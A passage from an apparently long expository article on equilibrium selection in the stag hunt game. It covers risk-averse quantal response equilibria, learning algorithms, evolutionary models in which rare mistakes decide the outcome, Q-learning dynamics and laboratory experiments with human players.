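At λ = 1 and τ = 1, the only equilibrium is p = 0.135. At this p, the stag is worth 0.142, which is 1.858 less than the hare, so the logit rule gives a stag probability of 0.135. The table lists the equilibria for other values of λ and τ.

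| Risk aversion τ | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0025, 0.50, 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.0025, 0.57, 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.0025, 0.83, 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.135 | 0.0025, 0.98, 0.995 |

The stag probability falls steeply with τ at λ = 1 because the risk-neutral curve branches there. At τ = 0.1, the certain payoff of 2 is worth only 0.2 more than the 50–50 gamble, yet the stag probability drops from 0.50 to 0.23. At λ = 0.5, even raising τ from 0 to 1 lowers the probability by less than that drop.

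At λ = 3 the players are precise enough to sustain joint stag, and risk aversion hardly changes how often they hunt stag at that equilibrium. But it raises the unstable middle solution, which players' expectations must exceed for them to end up at stag. When τ = 1, they must expect each other to hunt stag more than 98% of the time. The stag equilibrium is then close to vanishing, because it exists only if λ is above about 2.9, compared with 1 for risk-neutral players. In the hare-3 game, the minimum λ rises from about 3.6 to 6.8.

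For players who start from random choice, the curve stays below one half and leads to joint hare, because hunting stag against a 50-50 partner is worth less than 2 at any positive τ. The curve leads to stag only if a hare is worth less than hunting stag against such a partner, which means below 1.13 at τ = 0.5 and below 0.67 at τ = 1.

Once τ is as large as λ, the size of the stag almost stops mattering. V(p) is always less than −(1/τ) ln(1 − p), its value for an infinitely large stag. Putting this into the logit equation with τ = λ gives

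p/(1 − p) < e^(−2λ)/(1 − p),

so p is below e^(−2λ). At λ = 1 the limit is 0.1353, and a stag worth 4 already gives 0.1350. These players would hardly hunt more often if the stag were worth four million.

In the hare-2 game, the aggregate version is the less conservative of the two, although Mazumdar and colleagues describe it as the more conservative. At λ = τ = 1 it gives a stag probability of 0.164, compared with 0.135 for the other version. An adversary who can choose a separate shift for each action can always do at least as much harm as one who must choose a single shift for the whole mixture.

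### Why players must tolerate their own coin tosses

In an RQE, players are averse to the opponent's randomness but not to their own. The hunter from earlier, who subtracts a third of the variance and whose partner hunts the stag three times in four, values stag and hare equally, at 2. If this hunter were also averse to their own randomness, a fair coin toss between the two would be worth only 1.92, because it has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.75. The hunter would then never mix, even between two equally good actions.

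A stag hunt still has equilibria when players refuse to mix, because some of its equilibria involve no mixing. In games such as matching pennies, every equilibrium requires somebody to mix, and if players refuse, there may be no equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues cite Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou for this result. When players are averse only to the opponent's randomness, a mixture of two equally good strategies is at least as good as either, and an equilibrium exists in every finite game.

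With the entropic risk measure, an equilibrium exists with or without the restriction. A player who applies this measure to all the randomness in the game ranks strategies by the average of −e^(−τX). This is ordinary expected utility, so Nash's existence theorem applies. The restriction matters for the wider family of risk measures.

### Finding an RQE by learning

Computing a Nash equilibrium is easy in a stag hunt, but computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for large games in general. Risk aversion alone doesn't help, and it can even remove useful structure. For example, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss may lose that property when both players are risk-averse. In their main theorem, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that enough risk aversion and enough noise together make an RQE easy to compute.

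The method uses no-regret learning. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by playing the best single fixed strategy in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm drives average regret per round towards zero. If all players use such algorithms, the distribution of their joint play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one strategy.

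Such a pattern is usually not a Nash equilibrium. In the hare-3 game, suppose both players hunt the stag or both hunt hares, depending on a public coin toss. Each averages 3.5. Always hunting the stag would average 2 and always hunting hares would give 3, so neither player gains by ignoring the coin. But if each player instead tosses a private coin, reproducing only their own frequencies from the record, hunting the stag averages 2 and hunting hares gives 3, so both should hunt hares.

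To avoid this problem, the proof treats the imagined adversaries as real players. The two-player game becomes a four-player game:

- Each original player minimises a loss made up of minus their payoff, minus the adversary's penalty, plus a noise term.
- Each adversary's loss is the player's payoff plus the penalty, minus a multiple ξ of the other original player's noise term. The adversary can't influence this last term, so it has no effect on the adversary's behaviour.

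When the losses of a player and their adversary are added, the payoffs and penalties cancel, leaving a condition on the noise terms alone. If these terms have the right sign, correlation in the record of play cannot hide a profitable deviation. The players' average strategies, taken separately, then form a Nash equilibrium of the four-player game, and the original players' strategies in it are an RQE.

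The signs come out right when the product of the two players' noise levels is at least the product of the two ξ's. The noise level is 1/λ, and ξ is 1/τ in the cases that Mazumdar and colleagues work out, so the condition becomes

τ₁τ₂ ≥ λ₁λ₂.

For two similar players, the theorem requires risk aversion τ to be at least as large as precision λ. Changing the units of payoff rescales τ and λ together, so it does not affect this condition. The theorem needs stricter conditions when there are more players or when risk aversion depends on the action. It also extends to games with a fixed number of stages, which the algorithm solves backwards from the last stage.

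The result depends on matching the type of risk aversion to the type of noise. Entropic risk is paired with the noise that replaces entropy with ln q + ln(1 − q), and logit noise is paired with a penalty that swaps the two arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result does not cover the combination solved above, entropic risk with logit noise, because the entropic penalty curves more sharply than entropy when a partner almost never takes an action, and no finite ξ can compensate. With logit noise and the swapped penalty, the stag probability in the aggregate version of the hare-2 game at λ = τ = 1 is about 0.17.

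### Uniqueness and small changes in payoffs

The theorem guarantees that learning finds an RQE, but not that the RQE is unique. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives conditions for uniqueness. These conditions require the four-player game to be strictly monotone, which roughly means that the further the players move together in some direction, the smaller their combined gain from moving further. An ordinary stag hunt has the opposite property, because each player's incentive to hunt the stag grows as the other hunts it more.

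Strong monotonicity, which is stricter than monotonicity, limits how much the equilibrium can move when payoffs change. When each player has two actions, the players' strategies change by at most about 5.7/α times the largest change in any payoff, where α measures how strong the monotonicity is. As in the tractability theorem, the conditions depend only on risk aversion and noise. For two similar players with logit noise and the swapped penalty, the uniqueness condition is λ < 4τ.

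Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) contrast this smoothness with the behaviour of a selected Nash equilibrium in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In their example, two players each pick A or B, and each earns 1 if both pick A, α̂ if both pick B, and 0 otherwise. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both select A when α̂ is just below 1 and B when it is just above. An agent that estimates payoffs from experience can therefore switch from one action to the other because of a tiny estimation error.

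The difference is just as clear in the hare-2 game at λ = 1. When the value of a hare rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the stag probability falls from 0.75 to 0.25 for risk-neutral players, but only from 0.149 to 0.122 for players with entropic risk and τ = 1.

A game can have more than one RQE, although Gonzales and colleagues call the RQE unique by construction. The hare-2 game with λ = 2 and τ = 0.1 has three, at stag probabilities of about 0.02, 0.98 and a value in between, whichever form of risk aversion the players have. Somebody must then select one, and the selected RQE can jump just as a selected Nash equilibrium does.

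Where the conditions do guarantee uniqueness, they have a drawback that the smoothness results don't show. In the game of A and B with α̂ = 1, the two actions are identical, so swapping their labels turns any equilibrium into an equilibrium. A unique equilibrium must be unchanged by the swap, so each player picks A half the time and they fail to match half the time. Since the conditions ignore payoffs, this remains true if matching pays a million. Under aggregate risk aversion, this behaviour makes sense to each player, because mixing equally secures half the prize on average whatever the other does. But two people who could easily settle on A lose half of what was available. The conditions guarantee uniqueness for all payoffs, including those of coordination games, by weakening the pull towards coordination.

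### Evidence from people, and what τ measures

Mazumdar and colleagues tested whether their tractable region is wide enough to include human behaviour. For each of 13 laboratory games, they found values of risk aversion and noise inside the region that reproduce average play to within 1%.

This is weak support for RQE as a theory of the stag hunt. All 13 games are variants of matching pennies, which has only one Nash equilibrium, so the data contain no choice between equilibria. The model is also very flexible, with four adjustable parameters (a noise level and a risk aversion for each player) to fit two numbers per game, the average frequency for each player. The exercise shows that the region includes some realistic behaviour. A test of the model would set the parameters using some games and predict behaviour in others, as Haile and colleagues recommended for QRE.

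One of the 13 games comes from a 2003 paper by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, *Risk averse behavior in generalized matching pennies games*, which makes a stronger case for combining noise and risk aversion. It found that the two together explain play in such games much better than either does alone, and that estimates of risk aversion are similar across games. Risk aversion there is not specifically about opponents. It means that each extra dollar adds less to a player's satisfaction than the last, so a $9 prize is worth less than nine times as much as a $1 prize.

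In standard game theory, payoffs are utilities, which already reflect the player's attitude to risk. If 4, 2 and 0 are utilities, a player is by definition indifferent between a sure 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0, so setting τ = 0.5 contradicts the description of the game.

One interpretation is that the payoffs are money and τ describes how players convert money into utility. The entropic measure ranks gambles exactly as the utility function −e^(−τX) does. If players maximise exactly, action-dependent RQE is therefore Nash equilibrium with the payoffs converted to utilities, and 1/(1 + e^(−2τ)) is the threshold belief of the converted game. With noise, RQE differs somewhat from a conventional model, because it applies the logit rule to certainty equivalents rather than expected utilities. Under this interpretation, τ is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, which an experimenter can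 measure with lotteries.

The other answer is that the adversary represents the player's distrust of their own estimate of what the partner will do. Someone might accept an even chance on a coin toss but refuse the same odds when the outcome depends on a stranger. In that case, τ captures something that utilities leave out and that lottery choices would not reveal. This reading is closer to what makes the stag hunt difficult, but it fits badly with the rest of the model, because the players in an RQE know each other's choice probabilities exactly yet act as if they might be wrong. An experiment that offers people the same odds from a machine and from a partner could distinguish the two readings. Whether measured risk attitudes predict play in stag hunts has to be judged from the laboratory evidence.

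### Can caution raise payoffs?

In the strategically robust equilibrium defined by Lanzetti and colleagues, each player prepares for the worst behaviour within a fixed distance of what the opponent does. The distance is the amount of probability that must be moved between actions, weighted by how far apart the actions are. When the allowed distance is zero, the concept gives Nash equilibria. When it is very large, the concept gives security strategies, which for a single action means the maximin choice. Gonzales and colleagues show that this equilibrium is a special case of RQE in which the adversary can move freely within a boundary but can't cross it.

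In experiments with small matrix games, traffic congestion and competing firms, Lanzetti and colleagues found that robustness often raised every player's equilibrium payoff, an effect they call coordination via robustification. Competing firms plausibly gain because each one fears that its rivals will overproduce, so it produces less itself, which keeps prices high.

In the stag hunt, by contrast, robustness can remove the better equilibrium but not the worse one, and it raises the payoff in neither. If the adversary can move up to r of the probability from stag to hare, stag is worth 4(1 − r) against a partner who always hunts stag. Joint stag therefore survives for r up to 1/2 in the hare-2 game and up to 1/4 in the hare-3 game. These limits equal the sizes of stag's basins of attraction. Joint hare survives at every r because the payoff from hare doesn't depend on the partner.

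Risk aversion improves one equilibrium, the mixed one in the hare-2 game. The probability of playing stag rises to 1/2 + r, so at r = 1/4 each player's expected payoff is 2.75 instead of 2. But this equilibrium is as fragile as the ordinary mixed equilibrium.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, proved that risk aversion can help in games of joint effort. In their example, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away. Each loses half the square of the remaining distance, plus half the square of its own effort. Without risk aversion, each robot pushes 1/3 on average, and the object stops short. With risk aversion τ and a noise level of 1, the average push is 1/(3 − τ/2), which reaches 0.4, the best effort for the pair, at τ = 1. At higher τ the robots push too hard and their payoffs fall.

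Risk aversion raises a player's effort when it can replace the partner's, and lowers it when both players' effort is needed. A risk-averse robot pushes more in case its partner pushes too little. In a stag hunt, a hunter who fears that the partner will stay away does best to stay away too.

Qu and colleagues also prove that enough risk aversion rules out free-riding, which they define as a gap between the costs that the two players bear. The hare-2 game satisfies their assumptions, since its payoffs of 4, 0 and 2 equal a shared reward (6 if both players hunt the stag and 2 otherwise) minus a cost of 2 for hunting the stag. But free-riding is also absent when both players hunt hare, because neither bears any cost. At λ = 1, with action-dependent risk aversion, the average shared reward falls from 3 at τ = 0 to about 2.07 at τ = 1, where the players bear equal costs but hardly hunt the stag.

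## Learning models in which rare mistakes decide the outcome

The logit curve selects an equilibrium only if we assume that players start from random choice. Evolutionary models instead describe a population of hunters who play the game day after day. Each hunter responds to what the others did recently and occasionally makes a mistake. Enough mistakes close together can tip the whole population from one equilibrium into the other, so the starting point matters less as time passes. In the long run, the population spends most of its time in the equilibrium that is harder to leave.

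### Counting mistakes

Two papers in the same 1993 issue of *Econometrica* developed models in which rare mistakes decide the outcome. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob 1993) models a finite population in which successful actions spread while random "mutations" keep disturbing the process. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), players choose a best reply based on incomplete information about past play, and occasionally make mistakes.

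Suppose 20 hunters play the hare-3 game, and each chooses the best reply to what the other 19 did the day before. Without mistakes, a population that hunts stag will always hunt stag, and one that hunts hares will always hunt hares. Now let each hunter do the opposite of the best reply with a small probability ε.

If five stag hunters take hares by mistake on the same day, each of the remaining 15 sees 14 of the other 19 hunting stag, or 74%, just below the threshold belief of 3/4. These 15 take hares the next day, and everybody does the day after. Four mistakes would not be enough. Moving a population of hare hunters to stag takes 16 simultaneous mistakes.

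For small ε, the daily chance of leaving all-stag is therefore roughly proportional to ε⁵, and the chance of leaving all-hare to ε¹⁶. The share of time that the population spends at all-stag shrinks like ε¹¹. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time spent there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer, so all-hare is stochastically stable and all-stag is not.

In a large population, about a quarter of the hunters must make mistakes for play to leave all-stag, and about three quarters for it to leave all-hare. The first fraction is the size of stag's basin, and the second is the threshold belief. In any symmetric two-action game, counting mistakes this way selects the action with the larger basin, which is the risk-dominant one, even though nobody in the population reasons about risk dominance.

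In Young's version, hunters do not need to know what everybody did. Suppose each looks at ten recent choices by others. A stag hunter switches to hare after seeing at least three hares, while a hare hunter switches to stag only after seeing at least eight stags. The mistakes can happen on different days, as long as they are still in memory, and the number needed depends on the size of the sample, not the size of the population. With two equilibria, it is enough to compare the number of mistakes needed to leave each one. With more, one has to compare whole chains of transitions, and Young proved a general theorem for doing so.

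### When costly mistakes are rarer

The mutation model gives every mistake the same probability ε, regardless of how much the hunter loses. In the hare-3 game, a hunter who leaves a joint stag hunt to catch hare loses 1, while a hare hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 3. Lawrence Blume's 1993 model instead lets one hunter at a time reconsider, using the logit rule, so mistakes with larger losses are less likely.

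The long-run behaviour of this process has an exact formula, which is short enough to derive. Let N be the number of hunters and compare the state with k stag hunters to the state with k + 1. In the long run, the population must move up from the first to the second as often as it moves back down. To move up, one of the N − k hare hunters has to reconsider and choose stag. To move down, one of the k + 1 stag hunters has to reconsider and choose hare. Either way, the hunter who is reconsidering sees k stag hunters among the other N − 1, and so faces the same payoff difference Δ. The logit rule makes the odds of choosing stag e^(λΔ), so

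(time at k + 1) / (time at k) = (N − k)/(k + 1) × e^(λΔ).

Multiplying these ratios from k = 0 to k = N − 1 compares all-stag with all-hare. The fractions (N − k)/(k + 1) cancel, and only the payoff differences remain. In the hare-3 game they rise in equal steps from −3, when nobody else hunts the stag, to 1, when everybody does, so their average is −1. Hence

(time at all-stag) / (time at all-hare) = e^(−λN).

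With 20 hunters and λ = 1, that is about two parts in a billion. The average of equally spaced payoff differences equals the payoff difference against an opponent who plays each action half the time. Risk dominance depends on the sign of that difference, so in this model play always spends more time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The same result follows from comparing areas on a plot of stag's payoff advantage, 4x − 3, against the share x of stag hunters. To escape from all-hare, the population has to pass through every share from 0 to 3/4, and the payoff losses from mistakes along the way form a triangle with base 3/4, height 3 and area 1.125. For the escape from all-stag, the triangle has base 1/4, height 1 and area 0.125. The ratio between the difficulty of the two escapes is therefore nine to one, compared with three to one under mutations, because all-hare has the wider basin and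 mistakes there also lose more payoff.

In a large population, the ratio above equals 1 exactly where x solves the logit QRE equation. At λ = 5, the population therefore tends to stay near one of the two stable equilibria, at about 0 and 0.99, rather than the unstable one at 0.83. But in the long run it spends almost all its time near 0, wherever it started.

### Populations that like or dislike risk

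Hunters who dislike risk value an uncertain stag at less than its average payoff. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) adds this risk aversion to both processes. One randomly chosen agent at a time compares the actions using the entropic risk measure, where the risk comes from not knowing whom it will meet. It then chooses with mutations or by the logit rule, depending on the process.

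Their theorems for a single population cover every symmetric two-action coordination game, provided the population is large enough. If one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the other is the maximin choice, there is a single critical value of τ. Below it, only the payoff-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable, and above it, only the maximin equilibrium is. An equilibrium that is both, which they call super-dominant, is stochastically stable for every τ. These results hold for both mutations and logit choice, although the critical values differ.

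In their example of a super-dominant equilibrium, stag pays 4 against stag and 1 against hare, while hare pays 0 against stag and 2 against hare. Stag has both the higher maximum and the higher minimum payoff, so it is the better choice whether a player seeks the best outcome or avoids the worst. The hare-3 and hare-2 games have no such equilibrium.

Under mutations the critical value for the hare-3 game is the τ at which the threshold belief falls to one half. That is the point where a hunter values an even chance of 4 or 0 at exactly 3, so

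e^(−4τ) + 1 = 2e^(−3τ).

Substituting y = e^(−τ) gives y⁴ − 2y³ + 1 = 0, which factors into (y − 1)(y³ − y² − y − 1) = 0. The root y = 1 corresponds to τ = 0, which does not solve the original equation for the threshold. The other positive root is y ≈ 1.839, so τ ≈ −0.61.

Under logit choice the two areas have to be equal, which means that the value of the stag, averaged over all shares x from 0 to 1, must be 3. The integral of the entropic measure gives the condition

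4/(1 − e^(4τ)) + 1/τ = 3,

and its solution is τ ≈ −0.90.

| Risk attitude τ | Threshold belief | Average advantage of stag | Selected under mutations | Selected under logit choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | −1.00 | Hare | Hare |
| −0.3 | 0.63 | −0.61 | Hare | Hare |
| −0.75 | 0.44 | −0.12 | Stag | Hare |
| −1 | 0.36 | 0.07 | Stag | Stag |

Logit choice requires more risk seeking because it also depends on the depth of the basins. At τ = −0.61 the two basins are equally wide, but a hare hunter who errs can lose up to 3 and a stag hunter only 1, and the areas of their basins are 0.53 and 0.28 respectively. Between τ = −0.90 and τ = −0.61, the outcome depends on what kind of mistakes members of the population make, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use risk attitudes to steer the population.

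These are strong tastes for risk. At the logit critical value, a hunter would give up a certain 3.2 for an even chance of 4 or nothing. In the hare-2 game, the critical value is zero under both kinds of mistake, so even a slight taste for risk selects stag and slight risk aversion selects hare.

Mohammadi and colleagues extend the mutation result to games with any number of actions. If one action, when matched, pays δ more than the highest payoff from any other action, it is selected whenever τ is below −(ln 2)/δ. The proof relies on the fact that a risk seeker who meets a stag hunter half the time values a stag worth 4 at no less than 4 − (ln 2)/|τ|. In the hare-3 game δ is 1, so the bound is −0.69, slightly stricter than the exact value of −0.61.

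Earlier work had described the general pattern. Nax and Newton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run*, linked risk aversion to the evolution of maximin conventions and risk seeking to the evolution of payoff-dominant ones. Ryoji Sawa and Jiabin Wu, who studied reference-dependent preferences, under which people judge a payoff as a gain or a loss from some benchmark, introduced the idea of a super-dominant equilibrium. Mohammadi and colleagues say their mutation result for a single population agrees with both earlier papers on super-dominance. They add the case where payoff dominance and maximin conflict, the logit rule, and populations whose attitudes differ.

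In the last of these settings, hunters from one population always meet hunters from another. Suppose there are 100 of each of the two unequal hunters for whom the limiting logit equilibrium and risk dominance disagreed. The first kind gets 4 from a joint stag and 2.6 from a hare, so it hunts stag only if at least 65% of the second kind do. The second kind gets 1 from a joint stag and 0.3 from a hare, so it needs only 30% of the first. If the hunters are risk-neutral and make mutation mistakes, moving from all-hare to all-stag takes at least 30 errors, all by the first kind, after which the whole second population switches to stag and then the rest of the first does too. Moving from all-stag to all-hare takes at least 35 errors, all by the second kind. All-stag is therefore stochastically stable, which agrees with risk dominance but not with the limiting logit equilibrium.

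But if there are only 80 hunters of the second kind, 35% of them is 28, and all-hare becomes the stable outcome. Neither risk dominance nor the logit curve depends on how many hunters are in each role. The corresponding problem for logit mistakes is harder, because how unlikely an escape is depends on the joint path of both populations. Mohammadi and colleagues solve it only when one equilibrium is super-dominant and leave the other cases open.

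### Q-learning and one-way switches

Unlike the hunters so far, who observe what others choose, a reinforcement learner needs to observe only its own payoffs. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind, an agent keeps an estimate of each action's payoff and moves it a little towards each new payoff from that action. In the Boltzmann version, the agent chooses by applying the logit rule to these estimates. The exploration rate, or temperature, is 1/λ, so an agent that explores a lot has low precision.

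Suppose two identical Q-learners play the hare-3 game, and let D be the estimated payoff of stag minus that of hare. If learning is slow enough to average out the luck of individual rounds, then D drifts towards the true difference,

dD/dt = (4p − 3) − D, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−λD)).

The drift stops when D equals 4p − 3. Substituting this into the second equation gives the logit QRE condition, so the rest points of the learning process are the logit QREs. Stefanos Leonardos and Georgios Piliouras proved that smooth Q-learning converges to the set of QREs in a broad class of games that includes two-player stag hunts, even if the agents explore at different rates.

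Programmers often start agents with a lot of exploration and reduce it gradually. Agents that learn quickly relative to this reduction will follow the QRE curve from random choice, and in the hare-3 game the curve leads them to joint hare.

Leonardos and Piliouras also showed that a tiny change in the exploration rate can make an equilibrium appear or vanish, and that tuning the rate can select a better or a much worse outcome. Suppose the two agents have settled on stag at λ = 5, where each chooses it 99% of the time. If exploration then rises until λ is 3, they drift towards hare, because the stag equilibrium exists only above about λ = 3.6. If D has fallen below 0.32 by the time λ returns to 5, they continue to joint hare. With a learning rate of 0.01, D takes roughly 370 rounds to fall that far. After a shorter burst of exploration, the agents return to stag.

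A burst of exploration cannot reverse the switch, because agents who have settled on joint hare choose stag less than half the time at any level of exploration, which is too little to make stag worthwhile. If a hare is worth 1 instead of 3, the roles of stag and hare are reversed, so agents stuck on hare can explore their way to stag and stay there when exploration falls. A temporary increase in exploration moves agents towards the risk-dominant outcome, which may or may not be the better one.

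The smooth equation leaves out two features of real Q-learners. They update only the estimate for the action they took, so an agent that rarely hunts stag can have a badly outdated estimate for it. Random outcomes in individual rounds can also push them across a boundary that the averaged process never crosses.

### How long is the long run?

Stochastic stability describes a limit that can take an extremely long time to reach. The table shows the average time the 1993 type of population in the hare-3 game would take to leave each state if every hunter erred 5% of the time.

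| Hunters | Mistakes to leave all-stag | Days to leave all-stag | Mistakes to leave all-hare | Days to leave all-hare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 87 | 8 | 600 million |
| 20 | 5 | 390 | 16 | 10¹⁷ |
| 40 | 10 | 48,000 | 31 | 10³² |
| 100 | 25 | 55 billion | 76 | 10⁷⁶ |

The average time before a population stops hunting stag grows exponentially with its size. Ten stag hunters will switch to hunting hare within a few months. A hundred with the same habits and payoffs will keep hunting stag for about 150 million years on average, even though all-stag is not stochastically stable. In large populations where everyone interacts with everyone, past play therefore predicts behavior better than the stochastically stable state does.

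Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that waiting times can be short if people interact mainly with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each responds only to the two next to them. A hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour sees a stag share of one half, below the required 3/4, and hunts hares. If two adjacent hunters err on the same day, each keeps the other hunting hares, and their outer neighbours join in the next day. Hare hunting then spreads by one hunter on each side every day. With a 5% error rate, some adjacent pair will err within about five days, and the whole circle will hunt hares within about two months.

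A group of stag hunters in a circle of hare hunters shrinks from both ends for the same reason. Local interaction therefore brings about the risk-dominant outcome quickly and keeps it in place. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that when all mistakes are equally likely, everybody playing the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable on any network, so local interaction does not change which outcome prevails in that case.

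Small groups, neighbourhoods and small samples of past play are therefore the settings where counting mistakes predicts outcomes that might occur within an observer's lifetime.

### Whose mistakes, and when?

Mistake counting also depends on the assumption that people err equally often in every situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the error rate vary with the state of the population. They proved that mistakes then do not select among the long-run outcomes that are possible without mistakes, such as all-stag, all-hare or a 30-70 division of time between them. For each of these outcomes, some set of error rates produces it in the limit as the rates all shrink to zero.

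In one example, stag pays 8 against stag and 0 against hare, while hare pays 4 against stag and 6 against hare, so hare is risk-dominant. Hunters err with probability ε when hare is the best reply and ε^α when stag is. In a large population, any α above 3/2 makes all-stag the stable state instead of the usual all-hare.

The same calculation for the hare-3 game gives a cutoff of 3. Leaving all-stag takes mistakes by a quarter of the population, each with probability ε^α, and leaving all-hare takes mistakes by three quarters, each with probability ε, so the two are equally hard to leave when α/4 = 3/4. If hare hunters err one time in ten, stag hunters have to err less than one time in a thousand for all-stag to be harder to leave. Erring at a tenth of the hare hunters' rate at every level of ε would not be enough, because a constant multiple makes no difference in the limit, so the stag hunters'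 error rate has to shrink faster than the hare hunters' as ε goes to zero.

Bergin and Lipman suggest a reason for such a difference. If mistakes are experiments, people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have no motive to try anything else, while hare hunters might experiment in the hope of something better. An equally good argument supports the opposite pattern. Roger Myerson proposed that players should make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them, and the logit rule works this way. In the hare-3 game, hunting the stag alone is the mistake that loses more, so this makes all-hare even harder to leave.

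A third possibility, from a later paper by Blume, is that people experiment less in a situation the more often they have been in it. Whatever the population happened to do early on then tends to last. None of these arguments is decisive without a theory of why people deviate, or data on how often they do so in each situation. Bergin and Lipman intended their theorem as an argument for finding such a theory.

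### Learners with aspirations

One such theory is based on satisfaction. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) compares two learning rules for agents who see only their own payoffs. In the plain rule, each agent is a learning automaton that keeps a probability for each action. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it just took by an amount proportional to the payoff. With a small probability, it ignores these probabilities and picks an action at random.

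The second rule adds an aspiration level, a slow-moving average of past payoffs. If a payoff meets the aspiration, the agent learns from it as before. If it falls short, the agent reinforces the action much less, down to a small minimum h.

Chasparis studies a stag hunt in which stag pays 5 against stag and 1 against hare, while hare pays 3 against stag and 4 against hare. Hare is risk-dominant, and the plain automata select it. If both agents are playing stag and one switches to hare by mistake, it still earns 3, which is enough for its tendency to play hare to grow quickly. If both are playing hare and one switches to stag, it earns only 1, so its tendency to play stag rarely becomes established.

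When agents have aspirations, both mistakes disappoint them. An agent who deserts joint stag gets 3 after becoming used to 5, and one who abandons joint hare gets 1 after becoming used to 4. As the step size and then h become small, each of these actions gets only the minimum reinforcement, so the two equilibria are equally hard to leave. The outcome then depends on the second step, when one agent is hunting the stag and the other a hare. If the hare hunter switches, it earns 5, and if the stag hunter switches, it earns 4. The larger payoff reinforces switching more strongly, so the process favours joint stag. In the limit, joint stag is the only stochastically stable outcome, whichever action is risk-dominant.

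The simulations matched the theory. As runs became longer, the share of rounds with joint stag rose towards 1 for agents with aspirations but stayed small for the plain automata. Small errors in the agents' measurements of their payoffs did not change this.

The aspiration rule avoids risk dominance because it ignores the size of the loss from hunting alone, on which risk dominance depends. A lone stag hunter who earns 1 reacts in nearly the same way as one who earns 3.9, since both fall short of 4 and h is the floor for both. This helps an engineer who wants agents to find the efficient outcome, but it would be a surprising description of people, because it implies that the size of the loss has no effect on which outcome they reach.

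The rule also requires all payoffs to be positive, so it can't run on the hare-3 game, where a lone stag hunter gets 0, unless everyone receives a fee on top. Small steps make the final outcome steadier but slower to reach, and Chasparis concedes that the delay might be prohibitive in engineering systems.

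## Laboratory stag hunts with people

Experimenters have students play stag hunts for money to see whether people behave like any of these learners. The students sit at separate computers and cannot talk before choosing. They get a new partner in most rounds, so they can't build up trust with one person, and the actions have neutral labels such as 1 and 2.

Russell Cooper and three co-authors published the first laboratory stag hunt with people in 1992. A lone stag hunter got nothing, and a hare was always worth 80% of a share in a stag, so the threshold belief was 0.8. Thirty people played 22 rounds. The share of stag choices fell from 57% in the first round to 27% a quarter of the way through, 7% at halfway and 3% in the last round (Silva 2024, *Coordination in stag hunt games*). Nearly every model discussed so far predicts this fall. If 57% of partners hunt the stag and a share in one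 is worth 4, hunting it yields 2.3 on average, while the hare yields 3.2.

### Same threshold, different stakes

In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested whether people respond to the size of payoff differences or only to which action is better. In all three of their games, joint stag paid each player 45, a lone stag hunter got 0, and the threshold belief was 0.8.

| Hare pays against stag | Hare pays against hare | Loss from leaving joint stag | Loss from leaving joint hare | Optimisation premium |
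| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The optimisation premium is the sum of the two losses. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, stag's advantage over hare is

p(R − T) − (1 − p)(P − S) = premium × (p − threshold),

so the premium measures how quickly the better action pulls ahead as beliefs move away from the threshold. Under the logit rule, doubling the premium has the same effect as doubling λ. At λ = 0.1, the only logit QRE has a stag share of 33% when the premium is 15, 17% when it is 25, and 2% when it is 50. A larger premium should also make people react more strongly to what their recent partners did.

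Groups of eight people played one of three games for 75 rounds, with 64 people in each game. In the data that Dal Bó and colleagues later pooled, the share of stag choices fell from 53% in round 1 to 31% in round 8 with a premium of 50, and from 70% to 55% with a premium of 25. With a premium of 15, it started at 64%. In the last round, 24% of choices across the three games were stag.

People thus hunted stag less often when the premium was larger, as the logit rule predicts. But the opening shares of 64% and 70% are inconsistent with any regular QRE, because they lie between one half and the threshold. People start out more optimistic than an equilibrium with correct beliefs allows, and then learn.

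*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, by Dubois and colleagues, challenged the explanation because the three games also differ in how safe it is to hunt hares. With a premium of 15, a hare hunter's payoff varies by 30 depending on the partner, two thirds as much as a stag hunter's. With a premium of 50, it varies by only 5, one ninth as much. People may have hunted hares because doing so had become safer.

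To separate the two explanations, Dubois and colleagues ran three games with the same threshold of 0.8. The share of stag choices fell sharply when they made the hare safer and held the premium constant, but did not change when they raised the premium and held the relative safety of the hare constant. A higher premium did, however, make people choose best replies more consistently and respond more to past play, as Battalio and his co-authors had found.

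The two games that differ only in the premium are the same game on two payoff scales. Because λ is measured per unit of payoff, a logit model with a fixed λ predicts less stag hunting at the larger scale. The experiment is evidence against using the same λ for small and large stakes, at least for predicting how many people hunt the stag.

The table compares all the games in the pooled data that have a threshold of 0.8. Payoffs are scaled so that each player gets 100 if both hunt stag, and a lone stag hunter gets 0.

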